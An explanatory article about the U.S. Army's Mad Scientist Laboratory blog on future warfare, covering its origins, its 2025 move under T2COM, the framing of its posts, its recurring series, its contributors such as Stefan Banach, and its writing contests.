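# The Mad Scientist Laboratory: the U.S. Army's blog on future warfare

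## How the blog began and what the Army uses it for

The Mad Scientist Laboratory is an official U.S. Army blog about future warfare. Its posts cover drones, artificial intelligence, biotechnology, propaganda, the Russian and Chinese militaries, and much else that American soldiers might face in the next few decades. They include essays, short stories, and write-ups of podcast episodes. The blog started around the end of 2017, and its numbered posts had reached 595 by 8 October 2026.

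A small Army programme called the Mad Scientist initiative runs the blog. For most of the blog's life, the initiative belonged to the intelligence staff (G-2) of U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), the headquarters in charge of training soldiers and writing the Army's manuals on how to fight. The intelligence staff wants to understand the future operational environment, the Army's term for all the conditions (enemies, technology, terrain, population, politics) in which its forces would have to fight.

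### The initiative before the blog

GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?* gives the fullest account of the initiative's early years, drawing on interviews with its director and deputy director. The first Mad Scientist programme ran from 2000 to 2010 and ended because of continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2014 TRADOC was turning its attention back to the Army's future, and in 2015 it relaunched the programme. The team had five people, some of them civil servants and some contractors. The director was Lee Grubbs, a retired military intelligence officer working for the Army as a civilian. He still held the post in December 2024, when Melling (2024), in *Army Mad Scientist continues in its goal*, reported on one of the initiative's conferences.

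The team's five members could not be experts in robotics, gene editing and megacities all at once. Grubbs described the team to GovCIO Media as "connective tissue" between the Army and people who knew things the Army did not, and said that most of the knowledge that would matter lay outside the Defense Department. He wanted help working out what technology would make possible between 2030 and 2050, and how the Army would have to organise, equip and train for it.

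Supporters of the programme also worried about how large organisations think. *The Mad Scientist Initiative* (2016), a short paper from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), argued that outside partners help the Army to overcome "blind spots and groupthink". It used the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb's idea of the "black swan" to argue that organisations plan for events they have seen before and neglect rare ones, which can do far more damage. AUSA exists to support the Army, and its paper closes with an appeal for steady funding for such initiatives, so it is better evidence of the official case for the programme than of the programme's results. Matt Santaspirt, an intelligence representative at Army Futures Command, told Suits (2019), in *Mad Scientist Initiative Helps Illustrate 'Realm of the Possible'*, that the Army "always talks to itself" and that the team wanted to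 break out of the echo chamber.

### When the blog started

No exact launch date is on record, but the blog appears to have started between September 2017 and January 2018. In a July 2016 description of the initiative, the U.S. Army (2016) listed conferences, a monthly online speaker series and a site on the All Partners Access Network (APAN), which the Defense Department uses to work with outsiders, but no blog. The initiative's call for ideas of 8 September 2017, which survives on Small Wars Journal's *Mad Scientist* page, didn't mention one either. It offered contributors publication in a military or academic journal, an invitation to speak at a conference, and branded merchandise. By 30 January 2018 the U.S. Army (2018) was including a blog among the initiative's channels, and a call for ideas with a deadline of 15 March 2018, which appears in Small Wars Journal's *A Soldier's Letter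 Home*, gave its web address.

The undated GovCIO Media profile narrows this down. It describes the blog as having "launched just two months ago" and places a robotics conference at Georgia Tech in March, "nearly a year ago". The Army's description dates that conference to 2017. The profile is therefore probably from the first weeks of 2018, which would put the launch in November or December 2017, though January 2018 is just possible.

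### What it was for

GovCIO Media reported that the blog had two purposes. The first was to help the rest of the Army learn from the team's contacts in universities, industry and think tanks. The second was "crowdsourcing and peer review", meaning that the team would gather ideas from outside and let other people test them. The profile does not mention referees or any procedure for judging posts, so "peer review" probably means open discussion among people who know the subject.

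LittleSis, an online database of organisations and the people connected to them, has preserved an early version of the blog's "About" text, which describes the blog as "a marketplace of ideas about the future of our society, work, and conflict". That is a very wide remit for an intelligence office. One contributor to the initiative's APAN site quoted the line to justify posting an article on gun violence.

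Grubbs wanted contributions "even if they are different than how we might be thinking about the future". Nobody can check a forecast about 2050 against the facts, so the next best thing is to expose it to people who do not share the forecaster's assumptions. He was also toying with the idea of a regular contrarian on the blog, who would attack the mainstream view. According to GovCIO Media, most topics came from what the initiative and its network believed the Army should be thinking about, with further input from TRADOC's own futurists. Outsiders could also suggest topics, but the team largely chose the questions and then invited disagreement about the answers.

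The staff have described the blog in much the same way ever since. Allison Winer, the deputy director, told Suits in 2019 that the team often used the blog and social media to poll an audience or start a conversation. In an editor's note of February 2019, which Small Wars Journal reprinted, the staff credited crowdsourcing with helping them to "challenge our assumptions". In April 2024 the blog's front page led with the post *Crowdsourcing the Intellect of the Nation*, which opens with a note that again endorses crowdsourcing.

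### The blog among the other channels

The initiative held conferences before it had a blog, and for years they were its centrepiece. In early 2018 a typical conference had about 125 invited guests, while an average of 500 more people followed the live stream and could join a moderated chat. The blog took over reporting on the conferences to everyone else. After a conference in Austin in April 2019, the team posted its main takeaways within a week. For a wargaming conference in November 2024, which drew more than 150 people, Melling described using the blog for highlights and a full report, and APAN for video recordings. The team also planned a writing contest whose results would feed into the next conference, in the fall of 2025.

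The programme has held online talks since at least 2016. A new series began on 28 April 2026 with an hour-long session by Alexander Kott, former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, on how the Army can prepare for disruptive technology. Small Wars Journal's *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026) announced the series and referred readers to the blog for more. The initiative also has a podcast, *The Convergence*, and publishes its episodes as blog posts.

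*Small Wars Journal*, an online magazine about irregular warfare, was publishing stories and papers from the initiative before the blog existed. On its *Mad Scientists Initiative* page, the editors say they are pleased to help TRADOC "extend their outreach". Once the blog was running, the journal reprinted the openings of some posts, with the editor's note and a link to the rest. It also ran longer papers from the initiative in full, as well as stories by semi-finalists in the 2019 science fiction contest. This coverage is not an independent judgement of the blog's quality. In August 2018 the initiative named the journal's editor-in-chief an official "Mad Scientist", and he expressed his thanks in *SWJ Editor-in-Chief Named "Mad Scientist"* (2018).

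In one sense, the blog is clearly the initiative's main public outlet. It publishes more steadily than any other channel (one post a week in September and early October 2026), and the other channels repeatedly direct readers to it. In January 2020, for example, the team used Small Wars Journal to send people to a survey link in the blog's sidebar. The Army has even used the blog's name for the whole initiative. An Army caption in *Mad Scientist Conference* (Allen, 2020) credits the 2019 Austin conference to "the Mad Scientist Laboratory".

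But "main" doesn't necessarily mean that the blog has the largest audience, which nobody outside the team can know, or that it holds the initiative's most substantial work. Recorded talks and many of the longer papers are elsewhere. The post numbers also slightly overstate the blog's output. Some of the 595 posts are evidently reruns, because a list of the blog's old addresses at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) shows several titles twice, years apart. "The Swarm Mother", for instance, is both 368 and 471.

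### The merger of 2025

At the start of October 2025 the Army combined TRADOC with Army Futures Command, the headquarters responsible for modernisation, to form U.S. Army Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM. The Army wanted a single command to oversee how it designs, develops and generates its forces, according to *Army Futures Command, TRADOC Merge to Form T2COM* (Edwards, 2025). The merger was less of a change for the initiative than it might seem, since Suits had described it in 2019 as nested within both commands.

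The visible changes to the blog are small. Its address changed from madsciblog.tradoc.army.mil to madsciblog.t2com.army.mil, and the menu now has a link to the T2COM G-2's multimedia page. The team seems to have had a new banner ready before the Army formed the new command in October 2025. The banner above *591. Non-Kinetic Warfare and a Way Ahead* (Chauhan, 2026) has T2COM in its file name and is in a folder for September 2025.

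A year later the name at the top of the page changed as well. The header read "Mad Scientist Laboratory" on 17 September 2026, when Chauhan (2026) posted *592. Sabotage as a Service*, but "Mad Scientist" on 8 October, when Chauhan (2026) posted *595. The Evolution of the Loop*. The line beneath it was still "Exploring the Operational Environment". The longer name remained in the page's metadata, which browsers and search engines use, so the blog may have changed only its banner and not its name.

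### Who reads it, and whether it matters

There are no public figures for the blog's visitors, page views or subscribers, or at least none that a search can find. A few numbers exist for things near the blog:

- The *Mad Scientist Laboratory Anthology*, which a member of the initiative's APAN group uploaded in December 2018, had 1,924 downloads when someone saved a copy of APAN's *Articles of Interest* page. That was the highest count on the page, where most items had a few hundred or fewer.
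- On Castbox, one of many podcast apps, the Army Mad Scientist Initiative's *The Convergence* had 216 subscribers and 4,413 plays across 115 episodes.
- The recording of Kott's talk, Santaspirt (2026), in *Army Mad Scientist Speaker Series, "Next-Gen Technology and the Army's Transformation"*, had 3 downloads on the military's media site, which is a poor guide to how many people watched it there or live.

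These figures suggest a specialist audience in the thousands at most for any single item, but they are a weak basis for estimating the blog's own readership because they don't count people who only read its posts.

Influence is even harder to establish, because nearly all the claims come from the Army and concern the conferences. TRADOC gave AUSA a table listing what each of the first three conferences after the relaunch had "informed", including a strategy on the human dimension of war and an information paper on megacities. The U.S. Army wrote in 2018 that the previous year's conferences had helped develop its Multi-Domain Battle concept (a plan for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together) and its Robotics and Autonomy Strategy. Both claims may well be true, but "informed" could mean only that planners read a conference report, even if they then ignored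 it. The conferences also took place before the blog existed or when it was at most a few weeks old, so they are not evidence of the blog's influence.

The documented uses of the blog are within the initiative itself. The team has collected survey answers through the blog and promised to brief the interim findings at a conference. It has also published contest entries and conference reports there. The only evidence of wider use is the staff's own account. Santaspirt told Suits that the team presents its findings to senior leaders and key decision makers, and that if they decide or invest differently as a result, the effects might come to light "down the road". After nearly nine years, there is no publicly documented case of an Army decision that can be traced to a particular post. This does not prove that the blog has had no effect, because an intelligence staff does much of its briefing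 in private and Army manuals seldom credit blog posts.

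## How posts are framed and the series the blog has run

### One post, piece by piece

Recent posts on the blog share a layout. A typical example is *592. Sabotage as a Service*, which Chauhan posted on 17 September 2026. It is an eight-minute read about Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe.

Each post's number is a running count, regardless of subject or series. Nos. 591, 592 and 595 are all in the category "Uncategorized", the only category in the archived list of the blog's old addresses, which runs to no. 515. Readers can therefore trace the blog's series only by title.

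Dorsel "Flip" Boyer, an analyst in the T2COM G-2, wrote the post, but his name first appears in the editor's note. The byline and the page's metadata credit Kunal Chauhan, who only put the post online. The bylines of no. 591, by the retired colonel Stefan Banach, and no. 595, by James Giordano and Elise Annett, are misleading in the same way. Citations based on these bylines, including those generated by software, will credit the wrong person.

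The editor's note, in square brackets, comes next. In just over a hundred words, the staff welcome Boyer back, give his job, summarise his argument and end with "Read on!"

Boyer argues that Russia has revived a Soviet method with modern tools. During the Cold War, Soviet and Warsaw Pact intelligence services built networks for deniable attacks on NATO's transport, communications, energy supplies and arms factories. Russia later used professional intelligence officers for the same kind of work, and Boyer cites an explosion at a Bulgarian ammunition depot in 2011 and the explosions at Vrbětice in the Czech Republic in 2014. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled large numbers of Russian diplomats and undeclared intelligence officers. Russian services then turned increasingly to strangers hired online for single jobs. A handler might use an encrypted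 chat app to ask someone to photograph a building, install a camera, deliver a parcel or set a fire. The recruit may not know who is giving the orders. Boyer points out that the targets closely match the Soviet-era list, so the main change is in who carries out the work.

He credits the phrase "gig economy" to academic researchers, and in the opening sections he links sixteen times to outside sources, including newspapers, think tanks and King's College London. His claims there are therefore fairly easy to check, and the sections synthesize public reporting even though he works for an intelligence staff.

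Boyer chose a few of his links carelessly. He cites "academic", "government" and "press" reporting for the shift to online recruits, but the "government" link goes to the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. He links to Political Wire, an American political news site, for the claim that European governments have reported a growing pattern of attacks. These errors don't undermine his argument, but an editor who checked the links would probably have noticed them.

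None of the sixteen links leads to an earlier post on the blog, though some other posts do refer readers to earlier ones. In the editor's note to no. 591, Chauhan linked to Banach's previous post on the same subject, no. 436. In June 2025 the staff ended a podcast post with a list of their earlier posts and podcasts on large language models.

### What the editor's note does

Because of the byline, readers of no. 592 learn from the editor's note who wrote it and that he works for the same intelligence staff that runs the blog. The note also serves as an advertisement for the post. In April 2024, the teasers on the blog's front page consisted largely of the opening words of editor's notes, followed by a "Read the rest" link.

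The staff don't use the note to test the argument. In no. 592 they say in their own voice that the campaign "reflects a significant adaptation". They don't mention the expulsions, which raise the less flattering possibility that Russia is hiring amateurs because it lost its professionals, even though amateurs bungle jobs and talk to the police. The staff also repeat Boyer's view that the method minimises Moscow's risks, but don't say how often the operations succeed or how confident he is.

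The staff are even warmer in their note to no. 591, where they call Banach's analysis "incisive". Banach believes that the United States has been in a global "non-kinetic war" since soon after the Second World War. His examples include algorithmic attacks on citizens and foreign purchases of land near defence sites, and he wants an international convention and special training centres to deal with the threat. The staff do not raise the obvious objection that, under a definition this broad, much of the ordinary rivalry between states counts as war.

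The blog's staff sometimes use the note introducing a post to fit a guest into a theme of their own. They introduced a July 2025 interview with Jonathan Pan, the head of a defence technology start-up, with a long quotation about "agentic warfare", in which AI agents do much of the planning, then acknowledged that Pan had not specifically used the term. Two notes from August 2025 begin with quotations from TRADOC Pamphlet 525-92, the command's forecast of war between 2024 and 2034, and so present the guests as illustrations of what TRADOC already believes.

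The Army Mad Scientist Initiative's podcast listing still includes a note on an interview about GPS jamming. The note opens with a piece of "fictional intelligence" (a story built on real trends and technology) that the blog had run the previous week, in which China swiftly defeats Taiwan and the United States. The staff quote the story's technical details at length, then move to the real jamming in Ukraine. They label the scenario as fiction, but they present an invented Chinese capability and an observed Russian one side by side as reasons to worry about the same problem.

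### From two posts a week to one

In autumn 2026 the weekly post came out on Thursdays, with no. 591 on 10 September, no. 592 on 17 September and no. 595 on 8 October.

The blog used to publish nearly twice as often. Small Wars Journal's *Mad Scientist Project* page gives dates for the journal's reprints, and matching their titles to the archived web addresses gives their post numbers. For later posts, podcast listings date no. 423, the Army Mad Scientist conference preview, to 3 November 2022 and no. 508, the Army Mad Scientist Initiative's episode, to 3 October 2024.

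| Period | Post numbers | Posts per week |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to January 2020 | 18 to 204 | 1.75 |
| January 2020 to November 2022 | 204 to 423 | 1.51 |
| November 2022 to October 2024 | 423 to 508 | 0.85 |
| October 2024 to September 2026 | 508 to 591 | 0.82 |

A reprint or podcast may have gone up a few days before or after the post itself, but that makes little difference over two years. Judging by the reprints, the blog probably published every Monday and Thursday, then dropped the Monday post. Nos. 150, 152 and 154 came out on successive Mondays in June 2019, and no. 188 came out on a Thursday and no. 189 on the following Monday.

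It seems to have done so by early 2022. No. 388 is about urban fighting in the war in Ukraine, so it must have appeared after the invasion of 24 February 2022, and it came only 35 posts before no. 423 that November. The staff don't seem to have explained the change publicly.

### The recurring series

Reports on the initiative's conferences are the oldest of the regular features. A typical one is no. 142, the "top ten takeaways" from the April 2019 conference in Austin. Speakers there discussed robotics, artificial intelligence, space, planetary habitability, and law and ethics, according to MilitarySpot, which reprinted the Army's news story. The findings in *Mad Scientist Initiative Helps Illustrate 'Realm of the Possible'* include a need to set boundaries for AI and autonomy, and a warning that crowding in space will cause operational problems. These posts are convenient, but the staff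 chose what to keep, and a list of ten may leave out a speaker's doubts or a disagreement on a panel.

One conference can account for many of the blog's posts for weeks. Five of the ten posts from no. 419 to no. 428 concerned the "Back to the Future" conference of November 2022: two announcements, the preview, a related writing contest and a post of insights. The staff have also used the takeaways format for contests. In a June 2019 post, the opening of which Small Wars Journal reprinted, they identified the main themes of the stories they had received.

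"The Queue", a roundup of recommended material, has 14 entries in the archived list, from no. 49 (around May 2018) to no. 196 (around December 2019). The first ten are usually seven to twelve posts apart, or roughly one a month at the blog's pace in those years. The gaps then grew longer, with 30 posts between no. 155 and no. 185. The series stopped after no. 196, apart from a single return as "The Queue Redux" (no. 314), probably in the first half of 2021.

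"The Tenth Man" was the blog's series for arguing against accepted assumptions. The name refers to the idea that when nine people in a group agree, the tenth has a duty to disagree. The series had six posts. Nos. 67, 77 and 90 appeared between about July and October 2018; one was on a Russian military technology park and another on war in an AI world. Nos. 173, 182 and 188 followed in autumn 2019, all under the title "Challenging our Assumptions". The last, on the Army's future force, was published by 31 October.

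No source connects the "Tenth Man" series to the regular contrarian whom Grubbs mentioned to GovCIO Media in early 2018. A link is possible, since the first post in the series came about half a year later, but the match is loose because Grubbs was talking about a person and "The Tenth Man" was a label for occasional posts.

The blog continued to publish dissenting posts after the label ended. No. 392, for instance, is titled "The Army's Next Failed War: Large Scale Combat Operations", a kind of war that TRADOC later put in the title of its pamphlet. Readers can no longer find such posts by looking for a series name.

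Both series stopped within three months of the launch of the initiative's podcast, *The Convergence*, which first appeared on the blog as post no. 203 in January 2020. In its official description of the podcast, the initiative promises "divergent viewpoints" and "a challenging of assumptions", which sounds much like the job of "The Tenth Man". A small team may have moved its effort from the series to the podcast, though this is a guess based on the dates.

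The podcast, *The Convergence*, quickly became a large part of the blog. Of the 107 posts numbered 203 to 309, 30 have the podcast's name in their web addresses. Later titles drop the name, as in no. 508, "Taking the Golf Out of Gaming", an interview with the wargaming specialist Sebastian Bae. From November 2022 to October 2024, the podcast released 37 episodes and the blog published 85 posts. If every episode had its own post, interviews made up more than two-fifths of the blog's output in that period.

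A podcast post usually has an editor's note, a biography of the guest and a bulleted list of key insights, so readers can get the gist without listening to the recording. The staff paraphrase the guest in the bullets, so anyone who wants to quote a guest should use the audio. Episodes have recently become less frequent. The Army Mad Scientist Initiative released only two in the seven months after 11 September 2025, so written posts and reruns filled more of the weekly slots.

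Reruns are the hardest series to spot. At least six posts up to no. 515 repeat the title of an earlier one, and all six are no. 342 or later. Of these, only no. 390 is marked as a repeat in its title, which begins "Throwback Thursday" and continues with the title of no. 306, on Chinese ideas about unmanned operations in cities. No. 342, on the Arctic, repeats the title of no. 57, which was about three years older. Readers can mistake the date of an unmarked rerun for the date of the forecast.

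### The "weekly update"

No post in the archived list is called a "weekly update", though people sometimes describe the blog as publishing one. The description doesn't fit "The Queue" either, which was roughly monthly at its most regular.

An email to subscribers is a better candidate. When the initiative advertised its January 2020 survey through Small Wars Journal (2020), it also asked people to subscribe to the blog and watch for the results in a February post. The notice gives no details of what subscribers received, whether an alert for each post or a regular digest. The weekly newsletter advertised in the GovCIO Media profile is GovCIO Media's own.

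The phrase "weekly update" most likely just means the weekly post. An editor's note of 30 May 2024, in a listing for an episode of Army Mad Scientist's *Going Boldly* podcast, refers to "Last week's Mad Scientist Laboratory post", as if there were one post a week. The description would not have fit the blog in 2018 or 2019, when it published nearly twice a week. It is unconfirmed whether the Army has ever used "weekly update" as an official name.

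### What official status means

The staff's wording suggests that posts don't necessarily state the Army's position, even though the blog has an army.mil address and the name of an Army command in its menu. The staff write that Boyer "argues", Banach "contends", and Giordano and Annett "propose". They also call Boyer a guest blogger, although he belongs to the same G-2 as the blog, which suggests that no. 592 is his own analysis and not an official intelligence assessment.

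The menu above each post links to a disclaimer. Its exact terms are unconfirmed, as is whether no. 592 ends with a separate disclaimer or author's note, so it is unclear exactly which views the Army disowns. Some posts clearly carry more official weight than others. No. 499, for example, has the same title as TRADOC Pamphlet 525-92, a formal publication of the command, but it is numbered in the same sequence as short stories and contest announcements.

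The staff don't seem to have published any account of how they review posts. The initiative's APAN site, which is separate from the blog, has a banner reading "Information approved for public release", but that kind of marking concerns whether material is safe to publish, not whether it is correct. The Australian National University's research portal lists the blog's post no. 301, *Sub threshold maneuver and the flanking of US national security* (2021), as an "Other contribution" published by US Army Training and Doctrine Command. That category is sensible for a post without documented refereeing.

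The posts appear to be lightly edited. One of Boyer's sentences has no main verb. Banach calls the Chinese colonels Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui "Liang and Xiangsui", mistaking their given names for surnames. In no. 595, another of Chauhan's uploads, Giordano and Annett refer to "the titular question", but the title contains no question, so somebody may have changed the title without adjusting the text. The same post links to the Army's own doctrine manual on command, but to a copy on a Utah militia's website.

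## Who writes for the blog and how they are chosen

The Mad Scientist team, which ran the blog, wrote most of it in the first two months. Every member contributed, mostly to explain what the initiative had learned from its conferences over the previous few years. GovCIO Media reported only about five guest bloggers, with more planned, and described the usual guests as national and international experts, academics, joint staff leaders and people already in the initiative's network.

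By autumn 2026 the balance seems to have shifted away from posts written by the staff. A retired colonel wrote no. 591, a G-2 analyst no. 592 and two academics no. 595, while the staff supplied only the editor's notes. Three posts are a small sample, but the growth of the podcast also suggests a shift, since for an interview the staff choose the guest, ask the questions and write up the answers.

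### The groups of authors

When the staff write a whole post, they often write as a team. In post no. 154, on the 2019 science fiction contest, they report the themes "we were able to distill". Analysts elsewhere in the G-2 write under their own names, as Boyer did in no. 592.

Some serving officers come to the blog as students at a military college. Erik Keim, a Marine lieutenant colonel studying at the Army War College, predicted in May 2024 that by 2030 armed forces would blend their signals with civilian transmissions and stop relying solely on military frequencies. The staff summarise his post, probably no. 492, "Hiding in Plain Sight", in the listing for The Convergence's *The Light on the Hill*. Post no. 270 is based on a report by five other War College students about which technologies might converge by 2035. APAN's *Articles* page lists the five as "Mad Scientist Fellows". Three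 were Air Force officers, one was a Navy officer and one came from the State Department.

Robert McCreight, one of the retired officers, served in Army special operations. In 2023 he warned on the blog about "neuro-strike" weapons that could disrupt the brains of key leaders. The Washington Times (2023) attributed his claims to "a military expert" in "an Army blog post". Both descriptions are accurate, but readers could easily mistake his own warning for an Army finding.

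The academics can also have defence ties. Joseph DeFranco, whose field at King's College London was war studies, had been a fellow in biowarfare at U.S. Special Operations Command. His biography in a paper by Giordano, DeFranco and Bremseth (2020) mentions both his posts for the blog and his articles in peer-reviewed journals.

People from industry seem to appear more often as podcast guests than as authors. Ben Van Roo, a technology executive, wrote a post on how TRADOC could use generative AI, then gave an interview about it. Jonathan Pan, the start-up founder whom the staff introduced with a quotation about "agentic warfare", sells a decision tool for Army brigades. The Army Mad Scientist Initiative discloses this in his biography, but the interview is still partly about the merits of the kind of product he sells.

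The same podcast listing shows how an internship can lead to an appearance on the blog. Luke Miller, an undergraduate at the College of William & Mary, was an online intern with the TRADOC G-2 in the summer of 2024 and attended the initiative's wargaming conference that November. In 2025 the staff interviewed him in his role as director of his university's wargaming lab.

Foreign contributors are harder to count, because titles seldom give an author's nationality. David Kilcullen, an Australian strategist and former army officer, was the guest in no. 298, and no. 162 is about how the Australian Army educates its officers. The Australian National University lists no. 301, which suggests that its author had a position there, though the author could still be American.

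### A returning author: Stefan Banach

Banach served in the Army from 1983 to 2010 and led Rangers in a parachute assault into western Iraq in 2003. After retiring, he became a consultant. When he appeared on the podcast in 2022, he was also director of the Army Management Staff College, which trains the Army's civilian employees, according to the page for The Convergence's *The Light on the Hill*.

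Banach wrote about "non-terrestrial war" in 2022 and "non-kinetic war" in no. 436, from around February 2023. No. 591, which Chauhan posted on 10 September 2026, uses both terms. "Kinetic" is military jargon for physical force, such as bombs and bullets. Banach argues that modern war has a kinetic and a non-kinetic form, that each affects the other, and that the main battlefield is now the world's data, where national borders don't matter.

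Banach's argument is most specific about identity. Phones, sensors, vehicles and weapons continuously give off signals that identify them, and people leave behind personal data and patterns of behaviour. Banach thinks these traces now form a single target, which he calls an "identity meshnet". An enemy can use someone's profile to tailor false information to that person. It can also imitate a trusted machine to feed bad data into an automated decision, after which commanders may stop trusting their own systems. He concludes that the United States must hide the identities of its people and machines while finding and destroying threats "from an enduring preemptive posture".

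This is a plausible account of how such attacks could work, but Banach gives little evidence that they are happening on the scale he describes. In the sections that set out the thesis, he relies on Clausewitz and on *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese colonels. He names no cases of the algorithmic attacks or land purchases he gives as examples. Boyer, writing a week later about covert sabotage, linked to reporting on specific cases. Banach also says that targets often fail to notice these attacks. That may be true, but it makes the thesis very hard to test, because an absence of visible attacks would fit it too.

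His three proposals follow from the thesis to different degrees:

- **A "Non-Kinetic War Hague Convention".** The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 set rules for war on land, and Banach says that no laws exist for non-kinetic war. This is too strong, since many governments accept that existing international law applies to cyber operations. There is also a tension in his argument. He reads *Unrestricted Warfare* as a repudiation of international law, so it is unclear why he would expect China to obey a new treaty, and inspectors would struggle to enforce rules against attacks that the victims can't detect. A preemptive posture would also be awkward for a country asking others to show restraint.
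- **"Non-Kinetic War National Training Centers".** The Army already has a National Training Center in California, where units fight mock battles against a resident enemy force. The idea makes sense for jamming, deception and false data, because instructors can check whether a unit noticed them. It makes less sense for foreign land purchases or the manipulation of a whole population, which no brigade commander could do much about.
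- **Education and training within units.** The identity argument supports this best. If devices give soldiers away, soldiers can learn when to switch them off and how to recognise a false message. The proposal is also cheap, and it would be worth trying even if Banach is wrong about an eighty-year war.

### Writing contests

The initiative ran contests before the blog existed. Army Mad Scientist's *Mad Scientist Writing Competition Flyer* offered one winner an expenses-paid trip to present at a conference in August 2017 and promised to turn the winning paper into a short video. The team asked for "unorthodox" ideas about war between 2030 and 2050 that the Army was not already considering. Small Wars Journal's *Science Fiction* page lists a September 2017 statistical analysis that looked for themes common to all the stories the initiative had collected.

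The premise of the 2019 science fiction contest was a war in 2030 against a "near-peer competitor", a country almost as strong as the United States. Several stories share an invented setting in which the United States fights a country called Donovia over a place called Otso. *Thirty Minutes In Otso* (Bono, Horan and colleagues, 2019) begins at the Pentagon on 17 March 2030, with a character asking how a round of protests and a tactical miscalculation led to the crisis. Another story is written as news clips and after-action assessments.

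The senior judge was the novelist David Brin. Daily Illuminator's *Mad Scientist Writing Contest* (2019), on the blog of the games publisher Steve Jackson Games, passed on a call for entries that Brin had sent. The team received 77 submissions from inside and outside the Defense Department. No. 154 has the themes, links to the winner and finalists, and writing tips from Brin. The opening that Small Wars Journal reprinted doesn't list the themes.

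The staff told writers to assume a war with a near-peer in 2030, so 77 people writing about one isn't evidence that such a war is likely. The details the writers added themselves are more interesting. If many of them independently imagined the same weapon or mistake, the staff would learn what informed people were worrying about, though not whether they were right to worry.

Non-fiction contests followed. Small Wars Journal's *The Operational Environment in 2035* (2019) asked for essays of up to 2,000 words by 1 March 2020. The winner would speak at an event, and the staff would publish selected semi-finalists on the blog or a partner site. The next year's contest, "Competition, Crisis, Conflict, and Change", had a limit of 2,500 words and a deadline of 15 March 2021. In its flyer, Army Mad Scientist put two main questions to entrants, both covering the period to 2035:

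- How will competitors deny American forces their advantages and win without fighting? Entrants could consider cyberattacks, proxy forces, private military companies and ways to divide the United States from its allies.
- How will adversaries overmatch or counter American strengths in large-scale combat? The flyer suggested imagining a future Kasserine Pass or Task Force Smith, two early American defeats (in Tunisia in 1943 and Korea in 1950), or a "knock out" blow without nuclear weapons.

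The Army deserves credit for asking strangers how it might lose. But the flyer opens with a quotation from TRADOC's pamphlet on multi-domain operations, and entrants had to answer within that concept, so the Army was inviting them to find threats to its plan more than faults in the plan itself. No question is devoted to "Change", the last word of the title.

Other contests were for narrower groups. In 2021 the initiative ran one with a class at the Sergeants Major Academy. The semi-finalists were master sergeants, who wrote about the military blood programme, protective equipment, renewable energy for vehicles and the warehouse of the future. Their papers are on APAN. A 2024 contest for wargamers led to two "best of" posts, nos. 507 and 511.

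### "Calling All Creators" and its six questions

The initiative has used the name "Calling All Creators" for at least two contests. Captain Katherine Hathaway won an earlier one with "Kryptós", which the blog published as no. 346 in 2021. A later one opened on 10 December 2025, and its results are in Small Wars Journal's *First Runners-up for the Mad Scientist CALLING ALL CREATORS Multi-Media Contest* (2026).

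In the prompt, the staff observed that armies now field innovations ever faster and that their enemies soon find countermeasures, so a new capability gives an advantage for a few weeks at best. They asked how the Army and the other services could break this cycle and field capabilities with a lasting advantage. They received 29 entries, including haikus, riddles, posters, comics, short fiction, a video, an interactive website and a strategy game. The two entries that tied for second place dealt, between them, with fighting at machine speed in the "cognitive domain", teams of humans and AI, and layered defences against drone swarms.

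A panel of judges from the T2COM G-2 scored every entry on six questions:

1. Does it address the prompt?
2. Does it make a clear, coherent and compelling case for why the topic matters to the Army?
3. Does it explore the topic in a creative, novel and innovative way?
4. Is it "edgy", in the sense of expanding "our understanding of the Operational Environment in a new way"?
5. Should it be a blog post, or is it otherwise publishable?
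6. Is it a contender to win?

The first two questions test for relevance and persuasion. The third and fourth overlap heavily, so novelty counts roughly twice if the questions have equal weight, but the published note doesn't include the weights. For the last two, the judge gives an overall verdict, which leaves plenty of room for taste.

None of the questions covers whether an entry is accurate, whether any evidence supports it, whether the technology could exist, or what it would cost. The second comes closest, but an author can make a compelling case that a topic is important and still propose something that wouldn't work. An entrant who argued that the premise was wrong, because some advantages last much longer than a few weeks, might also lose points on the first question.

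These questions are defensible because a haiku has no room for footnotes, and judges who demanded proof would reject many of the odd ideas the contest exists to find. But the staff then say that the two runners-up offer "vital insights into the rapidly evolving Operational Environment", which is a claim about the real world that the scoring doesn't test. The Army can learn from the contest which ideas its analysts found fresh, but somebody else would then have to check them.

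### What authors get

The blog gave its contributors an award called "Maddest Guest Blogger". Seven posts up to no. 515 have the phrase in their titles. The first five (nos. 39, 81, 127, 186 and 217) came about six months apart between spring 2018 and spring 2020. The award then became annual, with no. 294 for 2020 and no. 375 for 2021, and it doesn't appear in the archived list after that. The titles don't show who won or whether the choice was based on readership or the staff's judgement.

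The other rewards are mostly recognition and access. In its 2018 call for ideas, published by Small Wars Journal, the initiative promised contributors a network of innovators, the chance to present at events and "a vehicle for you to influence how the future Army will fight". Some contributors, including Banach, also receive the title of "Mad Scientist". The rules of the 2020 and 2021 contests mention no fee. These rewards matter most to people who already care what the Army thinks of them, such as officers, consultants, security scholars and companies with something to sell. This may explain much of the author list even if the staff have no bias.

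### How open the blog is

Grubbs and Winer told GovCIO Media that Mad Scientist was "open to everybody". The initiative says on its Small Wars Journal page that it engages "outsiders and unconventional sources" through a "credible, fair, and transparent process".

This is largely true of submissions. The 2020 and 2021 contests required no connection with the Defense Department, and the 2019 call reached people who read a games company's blog. Rank doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle either, since a captain has won a contest and master sergeants have been semi-finalists. Government employees, unlike other entrants, must have their public affairs offices clear their entries. As a retired officer, Banach may be freer to criticise than a serving colonel with more recent knowledge.

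The initiative's APAN site is more open than the blog because members can post there themselves. David Leffler, who directs a body called the Center for Advanced Military Science, has uploaded several papers there on meditation as a way to prevent war. APAN lists one of his titles, on peace in the South Caucasus, three times. None of these titles appears in the archived list of blog posts. Leffler may never have offered them to the blog, but the contrast suggests that selection keeps the blog more focused while letting an intelligence staff decide which unconventional ideas to publish.

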